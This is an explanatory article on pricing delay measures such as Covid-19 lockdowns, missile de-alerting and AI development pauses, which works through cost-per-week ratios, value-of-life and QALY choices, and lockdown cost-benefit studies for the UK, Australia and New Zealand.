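# Estimating the costs of delay measures against the time they buy

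## What it means to price a delay

A delay measure is an action that slows a hazard at its source, so that the hazard arrives, or can act, later than it otherwise would. Examples include lockdowns against an epidemic, lower alert levels for nuclear missiles and pauses in AI development. The cost of such a measure is often harder to estimate than the time it buys.

In a lockdown, a government closes schools and businesses and orders people to stay at home so that infected people meet fewer others. The virus is still there when the order ends. Iwamoto (2021), in *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, treats most such restrictions as a way to "buy time", because they cost too much to keep up for long. They give hospitals weeks to free beds, or bring a vaccine weeks closer. In exchange, society loses production and schooling, and people go a long time without seeing each other.

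A missile on high alert can launch within minutes of an order. De-alerting is a reversible change that lengthens this to hours or days, for example by storing the warhead apart from the missile. The main danger is a launch on a false alarm, and a few hours may be enough to discover that a sensor was wrong. The engineering and inspections cost money. De-alerting also has a military disadvantage, because a government that really is under attack must first return its weapons to launch readiness.

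An AI pause is a halt or strict limit on developing or deploying more capable AI, either for a set time or until some condition is met. It would last months or years. Supporters want the time for safety research and for writing rules. The cost is mostly that benefits such as new medicines and higher output would come later than they might have. No pause has been completed, so every estimate of its cost is a forecast.

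### Added warning and usable time

All these measures produce added warning, which is the extra time between knowing of a danger and having to respond to it, compared with what would have happened without the measure. The part worth having is usable time, when people can do something that lowers the harm.

A week of delay was worth something quite different in the UK's pandemic response in 2020 than in 2021. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, none of the country's four governments entered the first lockdown in March 2020 with a strategy for when or how to leave it, and none gave enough attention to the possibility of a second wave. The lockdown still prevented what the Inquiry calls an unacceptable loss of life, but the governments used little of the time to prepare for the autumn. After the Delta variant emerged in March 2021, the same governments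 put off planned relaxations so that vaccination could progress, and people were vaccinated in every week they gained.

### The ratio, and what it is compared with

Health economists already have a formula for this sort of problem. The HTA Glossary's *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER)* is the additional cost of the more expensive treatment divided by the difference between the two treatments' effects on patients. For a delay measure, time takes the place of the health effect:

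**cost per unit of time = (cost with the measure − cost without it) ÷ (time available with it − time available without it)**

Two of the four quantities describe what would have happened without the measure (the counterfactual), so nobody observes them. Suppose a country locks down for four weeks, loses $40 billion of output, and infections peak in week 10. The cost of each week of delay then depends on what people would have done without the order.

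| Behaviour without the order | Output lost anyway | Peak without the order | Cost per added week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | $0 | week 6 | $40bn ÷ 4 = $10bn |
| Fearful and expensive caution | $30bn | week 7 | $10bn ÷ 3 = $3.3bn |
| Cheap caution that works well | $10bn | week 9 | $30bn ÷ 1 = $30bn |

The lockdown is the same in every row, but its price varies ninefold. If people's own caution had delayed the peak to week 10, the denominator would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

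The "no change" row is the easiest of the three to model but the least realistic. Iwamoto points out that a standard epidemic model with a constant transmission rate cannot predict the course of an outbreak, because people protect themselves without being told to. Economists still use it as a counterfactual. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, American restaurants and airlines lost customers well before lockdowns began, and sports leagues cancelled their seasons before governments banned large events. An analyst who ignores this voluntary distancing will overestimate both the time gained by a lockdown and its economic cost, because fear would have caused some of the delay and some of the losses anyway. These errors bias the estimate of a lockdown's value in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

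Another mistake is to decide whether to continue a measure by dividing its total cost by the total time gained. Take the "no change" row again, and suppose that lockdowns of one, two, three and four weeks delay the peak by 2, 3.2, 3.8 and 4 weeks, at $10 billion per week of lockdown. The four-week lockdown costs an average of $10 billion per week gained. The first week costs only $5 billion per week gained, but the fourth delays the peak by just another fifth of a week, so it costs $50 billion per week gained. This marginal cost is what matters to a government deciding whether to extend the lockdown.

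Scherbina (2021), in *Assessing the Optimality of a COVID Lockdown in the United States*, applied this reasoning to February 2021, when vaccination had begun but was slow. In her model, each further week of lockdown brings less benefit than the one before, partly because earlier weeks have reduced the number of infected people and partly because vaccination is shrinking the number left to infect. A government that cared only about infections would keep the lockdown in place until it reached its vaccination target. After weighing each week's benefit against its cost, she found that the best length was two to four weeks, or eight weeks in her main case if a more contagious variant took over.

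The marginal cost of delay may not always rise. Much of the expense of de-alerting a missile could come from the first modification, so a two-hour delay might cost little more than a one-hour delay.

### Pricing output, health and life

The costs in the numerator of the ratio must share a common unit, which in most studies is money. The simplest of these costs is output loss, the shortfall in the goods and services an economy produces compared with what it would have produced otherwise. It is usually expressed as a share of gross domestic product (GDP).

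For health, the usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year of life in full health. A year in poor health counts for less, so two years at half of full health make one QALY. NICE (2026), the body that judges new medicines for England's National Health Service, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. This threshold is a rule about what a health service will pay from a limited budget, not a finding about how much people value their own lives.

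Economists who want to put a dollar value on a lower risk of death start from willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to avoid a stated risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the standard illustration. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million for a change that prevents one death on average. That sum is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is not the amount anyone would pay to save a known person from certain death.

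Few people ever face such an offer, so most estimates come from wages. Economists estimate how much pay rises with an occupation's rate of fatal accidents, after adjusting for skill, location and other causes of wage differences. Suppose that workers earn an extra $1,000 a year in a job that adds a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 such workers, the added risk causes one death a year on average, and together they receive 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million for bearing it, so the implied VSL is $10 million. Official figures are of the same order of magnitude. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

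*The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post that follows the economist Peter Dorman, denies that there is any evidence that workers demand higher pay for deadlier jobs. If that were right, it would undermine much of the basis for the EPA's long-standing figure, because 21 of the 26 studies behind it are wage studies. The other five rely on what people say they would pay.

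Even a sound VSL is estimated from small risks, while delay measures usually address large ones. The Cato essay reports calculations by James Hammitt, a leading developer of the method, of how willingness to pay changes as the risk grows. A person would pay $990 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, $9,210 to avoid 1 in 1,000, and $48,600 to avoid 1 in 100. Dividing each sum by its risk gives a VSL of $9.9 million, $9.2 million and $4.9 million respectively. The essay therefore recommends about $5 million for Covid-19, on the grounds that the disease's fatality rate is 100 times the highest rate in the labour data. By its own figures, 0.6–1% against 2.46 in 10,000, the rate is only 24 to 41 times as high. The $5 million value depends instead on a risk of 1%, the top of the essay's range, and a lower risk would call for a higher value.

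The gap matters still more for AI. Explaining his estimates of worthwhile spending on AI safety to Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reasoned that society would pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% chance of one person dying. Hammitt's curve gives less than half as much for the same risk, and Hammitt found even that amount implausible for a household with $60,000 of wealth. No wage data exist for risks of this size, so anyone who prices a catastrophe with a VSL is extrapolating, and the choice of curve can halve the estimate.

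Using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) instead of the value of a statistical life (VSL) can change a cost estimate more than threefold. Scherbina put the future cost of the American epidemic without further restrictions at $1.3 trillion using the VSL and $368 billion using discounted QALYs, for the same infections and deaths.

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later costs and benefits count for less than present ones. A net benefit that arrives in *t* years has a present value of

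**present value = net benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t**

where *r* is the rate. In November 2026 the British government cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported. The change followed advice from Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, who also recommended 1.5% for projects that pay off most when society is in trouble, with pandemic preparedness as an example. A benefit of £1 billion in 30 years is worth £356 million today at 3.5%, £412 million at 3% and £640 million at 1.5%.

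The discount rate also determines the cost of a delay. If a benefit worth £100 billion arrives a year late but is otherwise unchanged, the loss is about £2.9 billion at a 3% rate and £1.5 billion at 1.5%. A delay can reduce the benefit itself, since a patient who dies while waiting for a cure gains nothing from it. Freeman and Groom also warn against applying a standard rate to projects so large that they may change the economy's growth rate, and a long AI pause would probably be such a project.

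### Money spent, benefits forgone, new risks

Money spent on things like test kits, inspectors and new missile hardware is the cost that receipts record. The Cato essay observes that conventional studies of safety rules often count only the extra material and labour a rule requires and ignore nearly everything else, which does little harm when the rule concerns an airbag.

The omission is serious for a lockdown, because most of the cost consists of benefits forgone. Irons and Raftery (2024) estimate that school closures in the United States reduced future GDP by $2 trillion because pupils learned less. This loss was not part of any government's spending in 2020. They also find that a combination of other measures could have kept deaths as low or lower without the lost learning, so the $2 trillion is the cost of closing schools, not a necessary cost of slowing the virus. Other forgone benefits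 have no market price. The Cato essay argues that losses such as missing the last chance to see a dying grandparent should count, but acknowledges that it has no dollar figure for them.

A delay can also create new risks. *Lives saved and lost in the first six month* (Yakusheva, van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues, 2022) compares the Covid-19 deaths that American restrictions may have averted with the deaths that the economic downturn may have caused. Similarly, two governments that hurry to re-alert their missiles in a crisis may frighten each other into war, and a pause that binds only careful AI developers could let careless ones take the lead. An estimate that leaves out such risks understates the harm a delay can do.

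### What studies can observe and what they must assume

Estimates made after the event have the best evidence, because output, spending and deaths are on record, but what would have happened otherwise is not. The UK Inquiry stated that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's complaint that this presents speculative modelling as settled history. The figure does come from a model, but so must any estimate of what an earlier lockdown would have done, including an estimate that it would have saved no lives.

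A cost-benefit study converts measured or predicted effects into money, which requires assuming a value for life and a discount rate. Iwamoto found that estimates of the costs and effects of the 2020 lockdowns were relatively stable, but the values researchers put on a statistical life varied more, and they reached mixed conclusions about whether the lockdowns were worth it. As the EPA explains, passing a cost-benefit test shows only that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

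Budget estimates use known prices, such as past contracts and wage rates, and make assumptions about which missiles, how many inspectors and how many years are involved. They can be quite accurate about money spent, but they leave out the other two kinds of cost, which may make up most of the total for nuclear forces.

Simulations can cover events that have never happened, such as an attack on de-alerted missiles or an epidemic that nobody tries to control, but they rely on assumptions about how those events would unfold. One assumption can determine the result. In *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19*, a British lockdown of any length does more harm than good on average if hospitals have unlimited capacity. If capacity is limited, the average net benefit is positive for any lockdown that ends between November 2020 and October 2021.

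Growth models, which project output over decades, can use data on past growth, but there is no data on the dangers of advanced AI or on a pause. Jones's calculation shows how uncertain this makes the results, although it concerns spending on safety rather than a delay. He ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, its timing and the effectiveness of countermeasures. The best level of spending was slightly more than 8% of GDP overall, but zero in about a third of the simulations.

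## How much output lockdowns cost

Of all delay measures, lockdowns have the best evidence on cost, because many countries tried them and statisticians recorded what followed. Output fell steeply in the spring of 2020 in countries that locked down, but it also fell in countries that did not, because people who feared infection stopped going out, sick workers stayed at home, and exporters lost customers as foreign economies shrank. The cost of the delay therefore includes only the part of the fall that the lockdown orders caused.

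The share of the loss caused by lockdown orders is hard to isolate because governors often issued them when people were already afraid. After a week of bad news, a governor might issue an order, but many residents would have stayed at home anyway. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, measured how badly this can distort estimates. They used location data from almost 45 million American phone users to count customer visits to more than 2.25 million businesses, mostly shops, restaurants, personal services and places of recreation. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the middle of April 2020. On the logarithmic scale they used, which lets successive percentage changes add up, this is a fall of about 0.9. A simple regression, whose only explanatory variable was whether a business's county had a stay-at-home order that week, attributed a fall of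 0.71 to the order, or about four-fifths of the total.

### Comparing neighbours

Goolsbee and Syverson then compared businesses in the same commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work) during the same week. In the Quad Cities area, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never did. In other zones, both sides of a border eventually had orders, but one side acted first. People on both sides followed the same local news and faced a similar threat from the virus, so a difference in visits should mostly reflect the order. The difference was 0.076 on the logarithmic scale, or a little over 7%, which is roughly a tenth of the total fall in visits.

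The estimate was almost the same whether the other side of the border locked down later or not at all. Visits fell by about 8% when orders began and rose by about 5% when they ended, and the difference could be due to chance. The busiest fifth of businesses in each industry lost more than 70% of their visits, while the quietest fifth lost about 45%. This is direct evidence of fear, since one would expect this pattern if customers were avoiding crowds.

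The total loss can be small even when particular owners lose a lot. Restrictions on restaurants and bars reduced visits to them by almost 30% and raised visits to grocers and other food shops by 27%. Much of this was business shifting between sellers, which limits the loss to the economy as a whole but does not compensate restaurant owners.

*Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (Andersen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) compared spending in Denmark and Sweden, where the virus began to spread in the same week of February 2020. Denmark announced a lockdown on 11 March, and a week later it closed shopping malls, nightclubs and hairdressers and limited restaurants to takeaway. Sweden banned large events and limited restaurants to table service, but let most private businesses operate freely. Sweden may have stayed open partly because its constitution does not let the government declare a state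 of emergency in peacetime. If it had instead stayed open because its outbreak was milder, its spending would be a poor guide to what Danes would have spent without a lockdown.

The data came from about 860,000 customers of Danske Bank and included card payments, cash withdrawals, mobile payments and online invoices up to 5 April. Spending was about 29% below its expected level in Denmark and 25% below it in Sweden. On this evidence, the Danish shutdown caused just under 4 percentage points of the country's fall in spending, or about 14% of it.

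The effect also varied with age. *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (ProMarket, 2020) reports that young Danes cut their spending by about 10 percentage points more than young Swedes, while elderly Danes cut theirs by 5 points less than elderly Swedes. The researchers' explanation is that the shutdown reduced infections and made shops safer for the people most at risk. They also suggest that the Danish laws may have helped the economy overall, because Sweden's GDP shrank more than Denmark's in the second quarter. The GDP comparison is much weaker evidence, because the bank data cover less than four weeks of the shutdown and many things besides the March rules could explain a difference in quarterly GDP.

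Orders that cost little can still be useful. Syverson told Chicago Booth that people take care until the inconvenience to themselves equals the benefit to themselves, and that they don't fully count the harm of infecting others. But such orders may also buy little time. Brookings' *Epidemiological and economic effects of lockdown* reports that American state and local measures explained only 9% of the reduction in social contacts up to the second week of April.

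### The case for a larger share

A border comparison removes everything that happens on both sides of the border, including any effect of an order that crosses it. Suppose the Illinois order cuts visits in Moline by 7 points and also alarms people throughout the area, which cuts visits in both Moline and Davenport by another 5. The comparison finds an effect of 7 points, when the order has reduced visits by 12 points in Moline and 5 in Davenport. The comparison also understates the effect if closed restaurants in Illinois cancel their orders from a food factory in Iowa, or if a national chain shuts all its branches after a few states act. With most of the country under orders, these effects could be large without appearing in the estimate. The comparison can also overstate the loss, since fewer infections in Moline may bring customers back to shops in Davenport.

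Goolsbee and Syverson call their estimate an upper bound because shoppers who rushed to the shops before an order, or drove across the border, would make the order's effect look too big. They found no sign of either. However, this argument applies only to shopping that moves to another time or place, not to losses that both sides of the border share. They also acknowledge that they have no data on sectors without walk-in customers, such as manufacturing.

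The comparison of Denmark with Sweden includes effects that spread within each country, but not between countries. Swedish companies sold less to neighbours that had locked down, so some of Sweden's 25% drop may have been caused by other governments' lockdowns.

Rácz (2025), in *Economic Costs of Distancing Policy Interventions*, argues that border comparisons leave out the caution that an order itself provokes, and tries to include it. The sample has 44 mostly developed economies, 32 of which have the data needed for the industrial estimate. Rácz assumes that voluntary distancing develops gradually, because people react to news at different speeds, while an order makes people change their behaviour at once. Phone-location data show a sudden drop in travel, of about 18 percentage points, around each country's first restrictions. Rácz attributes this drop to the restrictions and uses the movement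 that policy does not explain to measure voluntary distancing. The paper then estimates how much restrictions and voluntary distancing each reduced monthly output compared with the same months of 2015–2019.

Two months after the first restrictions, industrial production was down by about 16%. Rácz attributes about 10 of those 16 percentage points to the restrictions and 1.4 to voluntary distancing. Most of the rest is unexplained. If the model had not adjusted for voluntary distancing, it would have attributed almost the entire fall to the restrictions.

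The method's weak point is its assumption that fear grows slowly. Denmark's prime minister announced the lockdown in a televised speech, which can frighten a whole country overnight. Rácz deliberately counts such fear as an effect of the order, which is reasonable when a government is deciding whether to issue one. But if shocking news prompts both the order and the caution in the same week, the method wrongly attributes the effects of the caution to the order. The results for other sectors also suggest some overestimation. The model predicted that distancing would reduce construction by 27% and retail trade by 17%, but they fell by about 20% and 12%. Rácz suggests that government support made up the difference.

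Part of the disagreement may reflect a real difference between industries, because the two methods cover different parts of the economy. Rácz has no data on restaurants, hotels or personal services, and Goolsbee and Syverson have none on factories. Diners can decide to stay at home, but most factory workers go to work until somebody closes the factory. Lockdown orders could therefore explain a small share of the fall in restaurant visits and a large share of the fall in industrial output.

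Studies of jobs also attribute a larger share of the losses to orders. Gupta, Montenovo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of social distancing policy on labor market outcomes*, compared American states that acted on different dates. They attributed 40% of the unemployment to a nationwide shock and the rest to distancing policies. Goolsbee and Syverson had objected to an earlier version because employment might have begun to fall before the policies took effect. For GDP, König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, got mixed results from 42 countries. The death rate played an important role in some of their regressions, while the strictness of the lockdown was the more important cause in others.

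A tenth is probably the best available guide for a county deciding on its own. A national government's orders probably account for more, because they also affect the country's mood and supply chains, but two-thirds looks high for an economy made up mostly of services.

### The price of one week

The British lockdown of spring 2020 shows how much the share matters. An article on the website of Imperial College London puts the UK's annual output at roughly £2 trillion and the expected fall for 2020 at 9.5%, or £190 billion. The lockdown lasted about three months, or 13 weeks, so

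**cost per week = (fall in output × share due to orders) ÷ weeks of lockdown**

The economist David Miles and his colleagues assumed that the lockdown caused two-thirds of the fall in output. This puts its total cost at £127 billion, or £9.7 billion a week, about a quarter of the country's normal weekly output. Assuming a different share would give a very different cost.

| Source of the share | Share due to orders | Total cost | Cost per week |
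| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goolsbee and Syverson, US customer visits | 10% | £19bn | £1.5bn |
| Andersen and colleagues, Danish spending | 14% | £27bn | £2.0bn |
| Rácz, industrial production | 63% | £120bn | £9.2bn |
| Miles and colleagues, assumption | 67% | £127bn | £9.7bn |
| No voluntary distancing at all | 100% | £190bn | £14.6bn |

The total fall was uncertain as well. In a mid-2020 VoxEU essay, Miles and two co-authors used official forecasts of a 13–14% fall in GDP to put the cost of the lockdown at around £200 billion, or about £15 billion a week. The later forecast reduced this estimate by more than a third, with no change in the assumed share.

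None of the measured shares comes from Britain. The British government ordered people to stay at home and had the police enforce it, whereas the Danish government mostly just advised it, so the lowest costs in the table may be too low. On the other hand, the formula attributes a whole year's loss to 13 weeks of lockdown, although some of that loss came from later restrictions and a slow recovery. The cost and effect of a week of lockdown also depend on which measures it includes. According to Brookings, stay-at-home orders reduced transmission more than business closures did, at a lower economic cost.

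König and Winkler found that stricter measures lowered GDP growth in the same quarter but raised it in the next. Growth can rebound this way without the economy making up the lost output. If output drops from 100 to 80 for one quarter and then returns to 100, growth in the second quarter is 25%, but the 20 lost in the first quarter has not been made up. That would require output to rise above its old path for a while. In Rácz's data, output returned to its usual level after roughly six months but did not go above it, so the loss was permanent.

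### Costs that quarterly output leaves out

Most of the economic cost of closing schools comes years later, when the pupils are working and earning less. To estimate it, economists start with the change in test scores. Average maths scores in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an American national test, fell by 8 points between 2019 and 2022. The Stanford economist Eric Hanushek equates this with 0.6 to 0.8 of a year of school, The Dallas Express reports. Economists then convert the drop in scores into lost earnings, using records of how adults' pay varies with their test results. Education Next's *Generation Lost* puts the loss at 6% of lifetime earnings for the average pupil affected. For someone who would otherwise have earned $1.2 million, that is $72,000, close to Hanushek's figure of $70,000.

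The second step is open to dispute. According to LA School Report, the economists Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger also started from NAEP maths scores but estimated a loss of only 1.6% of earnings, or $19,000 for the same pupil. Their national total is $900 billion, compared with $31 trillion for Hanushek and Bradley Strauss. The two estimates of pupils' own losses differ less than fourfold, so most of the gap between the national totals must come from elsewhere. Hanushek and Strauss also assume that a less skilled workforce slows innovation and therefore economic growth, so that even people who missed no lessons end up poorer.

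Kane has since said that later academic recovery could reduce the $900 billion to $600 billion, according to K-12 Dive. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives an output loss of nearly 4% of GDP for the United States, which would be around $850 billion. Both $600 billion and $900 billion are substantial next to that loss, and Irons and Raftery's estimate of $2 trillion for school closures is more than double it.

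In the newest test results, reported by Hanushek (2026) in *Putting Pandemic Learning Loss in Perspective*, American nine-year-olds scored higher in 2025 than in 2022, and their reading was back to its level just before the pandemic. But the children tested in 2025 were about four in the spring of 2020, and most had not started school, so their scores don't show whether the pupils who missed lessons have caught up.

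In most industrialised countries, fifteen-year-olds who sat the international PISA tests in 2025 read worse than fifteen-year-olds had three years earlier, though British pupils held steady (Sawchuk 2026, *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*). School closures, which happened when these pupils were about ten, may be one cause. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) lists others, including shorter attention spans, a lack of teachers and excessive use of AI. Hanushek also places the pandemic losses within a broader decline in American achievement this century. Attributing the whole drop since 2019 to school closures would repeat the before-and-after mistake that Goolsbee and Syverson corrected for shop visits.

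Early estimates of lost learning can also be far off. In Penn Wharton Budget Model's *COVID-19 Learning Loss* (2021), new test data lowered the estimated average loss in maths from 0.8 of a school year to 0.4.

Adding all public debt to lost output would count much of the same loss twice. A waiter who normally produces £500 of services a week might receive £400 of borrowed public money while the restaurant is empty. Society loses the £500 of services, and the £400 is a transfer to the waiter from future taxpayers. The borrowing also adds a cost if the taxes that repay it discourage work or investment. If each pound of tax does 20p of damage in this way, the £400 adds £80 to the total cost.

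Postponed medical care was a cost from the first weeks. Miles and his co-authors report that British referrals for cancer investigations were down by 70% in April 2020, and planned hospital admissions by 75%. GDP may include the lost output from a cancelled operation, but not the harm to a patient whose tumour goes undetected for another six months. Here too, the orders were only one cause. Some patients would have avoided hospitals out of fear anyway, and without a lockdown the wards might have had even less room for them.

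The British estimates above also leave out the loss of liberty, which one could price by how much people would pay to avoid it. If each of the UK's roughly 67 million residents would have paid £50 to be free of the rules for a week, the loss comes to about £3.4 billion a week, more than twice the output cost in the first row of the table. The £50 is only an illustration. Someone who would have stayed at home anyway might pay almost nothing, while a healthy twenty-year-old living alone might pay a great deal.

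## Cost per life-year in lockdown studies

Economists who have decided how much lost output to blame on lockdown orders can divide it by the health that the orders saved:

**cost per life-year = cost of the orders ÷ (deaths prevented × healthy years lost per death)**

A lockdown passes this test if the result is below what the government normally pays for a QALY. Researchers who applied this test, or a similar one, to the lockdowns of 2020 reached opposite conclusions, in one case about the same country. They had much the same records of output and deaths, but disagreed about how many people would have died without the lockdown orders and how much preventing a death is worth.

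### The British case

Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020), in *Stay at Home, Protect the National Health Service, Save Lives*, weighed the British lockdown of March to June 2020. For their most favourable case, they took Imperial College's forecast of 500,000 deaths if nobody changed their behaviour and subtracted the 60,000 or so excess deaths that had occurred. That left 440,000 lives saved. Going by age alone, each person who died lost about 10 years of life. They valued each year at £30,000, the most that NICE would then normally pay for a QALY:

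**440,000 lives × 10 years × £30,000 = £132 billion**

They added £20,000 per life for the hospital care those patients would have needed, which raises the benefit to £141 billion. Their lowest estimate of the cost was 9% of GDP, or around £200 billion, so even in this case the cost was 40% higher than the benefit. They thought 5 QALYs per death was more realistic than 10, because many of those who died were already ill. For example, a third of the patients who died of Covid-19 in English hospitals had diabetes, compared with 5% of the general population. Under the assumptions they considered more realistic, the costs were over five times the benefits.

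The Bank of England later forecast a 9.5% fall in output, which is a loss of £209 billion on annual output of £2.2 trillion. Miles and his co-authors attributed two-thirds of the loss to the lockdown, or £139 billion. At that cost, their favourable case roughly breaks even.

British officials also use higher values of life than NICE does. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 in its Green Book, a guide to appraising public projects, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). For road deaths, officials use the value of a prevented fatality, the British name for the VSL, which is about £2 million according to Dolan and Jenkins's *Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented* (2020).

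Some estimates of the lives saved are also much lower than 440,000. Imperial College London reports that Rickard Nyman and Paul Ormerod compared deaths in England and Wales with deaths in Sweden and concluded that the British lockdown saved about 20,000 lives. The table starts from the £132 billion benefit and the full £209 billion loss, leaves out the hospital savings, and shows how the results change under different assumptions.

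| Assumptions | Benefit | Cost | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 440,000 lives at £300,000 each, all lost output | £132bn | £209bn | −£77bn |
| Same, but two-thirds of lost output | £132bn | £139bn | −£7bn |
| Same, but a tenth of lost output | £132bn | £21bn | +£111bn |
| 440,000 lives at £700,000 each (£70,000 per QALY), all lost output | £308bn | £209bn | +£99bn |
| 440,000 lives at £2m each, all lost output | £880bn | £209bn | +£671bn |
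| 20,000 lives at £300,000 each, all lost output | £6bn | £209bn | −£203bn |
| 20,000 lives at £300,000 each, a tenth of lost output | £6bn | £21bn | −£15bn |
| 20,000 lives at £2m each, a tenth of lost output | £40bn | £21bn | +£19bn |

Either using a higher value of life or attributing a much smaller share of the lost output to the orders is enough to reverse the first result. But the third row's assumptions are inconsistent, because voluntary caution lowers both the cost of the orders and the number of lives they save. The 440,000 lives come from a forecast without voluntary caution, so they should be compared with a cost that includes most of the lost output.

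An analyst can reasonably combine many lives saved with most of the cost, or few lives saved with a small part of it. In both cases the lockdown fails a cost-benefit test at £300,000 a life and passes at £2 million. At £700,000 it passes with many lives saved and fails with few, when the benefit is £14 billion and the cost £21 billion. For Britain, the verdict depends more on the value placed on a life than on the counterfactual, as long as the analyst uses the same counterfactual for lives and costs and the true number of lives saved is not far below 20,000.

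### Two answers for Australia

In 2020, the economists Richard Holden and Bruce Preston argued in The Conversation that Australia's shutdown was clearly worthwhile. They compared it with letting the virus spread until enough people were immune to end the epidemic. If 90% of 25 million people caught it and 1% of those died, there would be 225,000 deaths. At the government's usual VSL of A$4.9 million, preventing those deaths was worth A$1.1 trillion. They expected the recession to cost A$180 billion and attributed half of that to the shutdown orders, so the benefit was about 12 times the cost of A$90 billion.

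*A cost–benefit analysis of COVID-19 lockdowns in Australia* (Lally, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared lockdown with mitigation, a milder policy that restricts some activities but does not confine most people to their homes. From death rates in Europe and the Americas, Lally estimated that mitigation would have led to 11,500–40,000 more deaths than lockdown. Each victim would have lost five years of life, which count as four QALYs because most were in poor health, so the lockdowns saved at most 160,000 QALYs.

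For the cost, Lally added up several years of shortfall against the Treasury's pre-pandemic forecasts, which came to A$437 billion, and charged 40% of it to the lockdowns. After deductions for the hospital treatment and sick leave that mitigation would have involved, the cost was A$159 billion, or at least A$990,000 per QALY. The usual Australian threshold is A$100,000. (The paper's abstract gives a ratio of at least 11, while this calculation gives just under 10. Lally's separate calculation from information available in March 2020 does give 11.)

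Holden and Preston's ratio of benefit to cost is about 120 times Lally's, even with Lally's highest death toll. Their cost is lower by a factor of 1.8, and their death toll is higher by a factor of 5.6. The largest difference is in the value of preventing a death, which is A$4.9 million for them and A$400,000 for Lally, a factor of 12. At Lally's value, preventing Holden and Preston's 225,000 deaths would have been worth A$90 billion, equal to their estimate of the shutdown's cost. At Holden and Preston's value, preventing Lally's 40,000 deaths would be worth A$196 billion, so the lockdowns would pass a cost-benefit test, though with 11,500 deaths they would still fail.

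Neither counterfactual is very convincing. Holden and Preston assume that 90% of Australians would have caught the virus, which requires people to keep mixing, but also that people's own caution would have caused much of the recession. These assumptions conflict in the same way as those in the third row of the British table, and they make the shutdown look too good.

Lally's estimate also has a weakness, in that it may understate deaths under mitigation. In a comparison of 33 European countries, stricter rules had no statistically significant effect on death rates, so Lally used the European average as the death rate to expect from mitigation. But most of those countries had locked down. If their lockdowns saved lives, mitigation would have led to more deaths than the average suggests, and such an effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 33 very different countries.

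Still, the cost per QALY stays above the threshold under very different assumptions. Lally notes that another model predicted 114,000 additional deaths, which would still put the cost at about A$350,000 per QALY. *Are We Better-Off?*, another Australian analysis, argues that victims of the later Delta variant would have lost 10–12 years each rather than five. That would cut Lally's figure roughly in half, to around five times the threshold.

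*The Costs and Benefits of Covid-19 Lockdowns in New Zealand* (Lally, 2021) used the same method for a country that had recorded only 26 deaths by June 2021. Lally estimated that mitigation would have led to 1,750–4,600 more deaths, and that the lockdowns cost NZ$17 billion and saved at most 18,400 QALYs. After the same kind of deductions, the cost is at least NZ$826,000 per QALY, 13 times the benchmark of NZ$62,000.

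| Study | Without the lockdown | Deaths prevented | Value placed on health | Costs counted | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miles and colleagues, UK | At worst, no change in behaviour | 20,000–440,000 | £30,000 per QALY, 5 or 10 per death | Lost GDP, at least £200bn | Cost at least 1.4 times the benefit |
| Lally, Australia | Mitigation | 11,500–40,000 | A$100,000 per QALY, 4 per death | 40% of lost GDP, less the costs of illness | Cost about 10 times the threshold |
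| Lally, New Zealand | Mitigation | 1,750–4,600 | NZ$62,000 per QALY, 4 per death | 40% of lost GDP, less the costs of illness | Cost at least 13 times the threshold |
| Holden and Preston in The Conversation, Australia | Spread to herd immunity | 225,000 | A$4.9m per death | Half of lost GDP, A$90bn | Benefit 12 times the cost |

None of these calculations includes the cost of lost schooling or lost liberty. Lally also subtracted the harm that job losses do to health, which raised the Australian cost to A$5.3 million per QALY. This result is very sensitive to the estimate of harm per lost job, which Lally had halved. Even with the halved estimate, the subtraction removes 130,000 of the 160,000 QALYs. With the original estimate, the lockdowns would have saved no QALYs, and the ratio would have no meaning.

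*Economic evaluation of strategies against coronavirus*, a systematic review, found seven economic evaluations of lockdowns, six of which favoured some alternative. The seventh, an American study, estimated a net benefit of about $299 billion, and it compared suppression with no intervention at all. The number of studies on each side doesn't settle whether lockdowns are worth their cost.

### Which value of life to use

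Lally argues for a QALY threshold on the grounds that a year of healthy life should count the same whether a lockdown or a cancer drug saves it. Lally also objects that a VSL assigns the same value to one extra day for one person as to fifty extra years for another. The economist Richard Layard and colleagues had proposed valuing a year of life at £750,000. In their VoxEU essay, Miles and his co-authors ask why, if that value were right, no government spends anything like that on health. They think two or three times the NICE figure might be defensible, but not twenty times.

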